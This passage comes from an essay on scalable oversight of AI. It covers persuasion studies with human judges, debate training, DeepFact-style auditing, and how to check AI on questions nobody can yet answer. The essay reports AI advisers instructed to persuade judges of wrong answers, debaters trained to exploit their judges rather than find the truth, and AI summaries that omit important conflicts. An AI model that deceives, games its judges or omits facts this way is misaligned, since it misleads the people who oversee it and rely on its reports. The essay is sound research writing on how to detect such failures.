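The non-experts gave up a correct answer in half the sessions where the adviser argued against it. Among those with mainstream views, the figure was 61 per cent. An evaluation that relied on such judges would count many of an AI's persuasive errors as correct.

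The experts did much better, perhaps because they knew the field, had already researched the claim, and could look up the evidence. Huang and colleagues also told them that both their own labels and the AI's would contain mistakes. But the AI in that study was meant to be accurate, while the COVID-19 adviser had instructions to persuade. Nobody yet knows how well the experts would have done with an AI instructed to persuade them of wrong answers.

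Training could make this problem worse, because an AI rewarded for convincing a judge may learn what convinces judges instead of what is true. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 study they cite, debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method, so the outcome seems to depend on the details.

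Defenders of debate reply that the opponent is there to expose persuasive errors. The COVID-19 study partly supports them. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of the debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of the sessions with a single adviser. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate than after a session with a single adviser.

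Another proposal is to use several judges with different backgrounds, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. The weighted vote had the highest accuracy of the human protocols in the 2026 study. The researchers also let AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

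These checks don't protect against omissions. Auditors in *DeepFact* judged sentences in the reports, and debaters argue about proposed answers. If an AI's summary of the traffic leaves out a conflict, nobody has a claim about it to dispute.

### Situations too fast to audit

A session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes. Huang and colleagues report that a difficult research claim can take hours, and they needed more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes each on average. An air traffic controller who learns of a conflict four minutes ahead has time to check two altitudes but not to hold a debate.

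Reviewers who check an AI's warnings against recordings afterwards, as in the earlier example of correcting an AI's conflict rate, may reject a correct warning if the AI relied on a radio call that nobody recorded.

Auditing also takes less work as the key improves. In *DeepFact*, the number of claims that needed expert work fell from 621 in the first round to 182 in the last, and the three rounds of auditing together took about a third of the total time. A simulation based on the recorded decisions suggests that evaluators could save more work by auditing only a random half of the disagreements in each round, with accuracy still reaching 85.3 per cent by the end, compared with 90.9 per cent for the full audit.

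These savings do not help the controller decide about the warning on her screen. She has to rely on the system's record in earlier audits, and that record may not apply if the present situation is unlike the ones people have audited.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Every figure in this section for people's accuracy comes from questions to which the researchers had the answers. But the procedures are meant for questions that no human can answer, and people may be worse at checking those.

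Huang and colleagues did not need to be experts to create the false claims hidden in *DeepFact*, because they only had to confirm that each alteration had introduced an error. After the study, they showed the experts who took part how they had made the claims, and the experts agreed with 99.3 per cent of the known answers. People could therefore recognise these mistakes once someone had pointed them out, but an AI that knows more than its auditors may make mistakes that they cannot recognise even then. The team plans to keep improving the answer key until accuracy on the hidden claims reaches 100 per cent, but that would only show that auditors can catch the kinds of errors the team knew how to create.

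*DeepFact* responds by continuing to check the procedure as the AI improves. The team monitors accuracy on the hidden claims, records every version of the key, and calls the experts back once revisions have changed more than 5 per cent of the labels. This should reveal a general decline in audit quality, but it would not reveal a decline limited to the hardest questions, because the hidden claims include only those the team could settle.

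Researchers who study debate can instead vary the gap in ability between debater and judge and see whether debate still helps as the gap widens. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 result that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A superhuman AI would meet that condition, so debate might become more useful as AI improves. Their own results, however, show no clear trend. People were further behind the debaters than GPT-5.2 was and gained more from debate, but in most settings the weaker AI judges showed no comparable gains.

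Evaluators could test human checkers on questions that nobody can answer yet but that a measurement will soon settle. For example, radiologists could check an AI's readings of scans from patients due to have a biopsy the following week, and record their verdicts before the biopsy results arrive. These results would then show whether the radiologists had accepted the correct readings and rejected the wrong ones, including in cases that none of them could have diagnosed alone.
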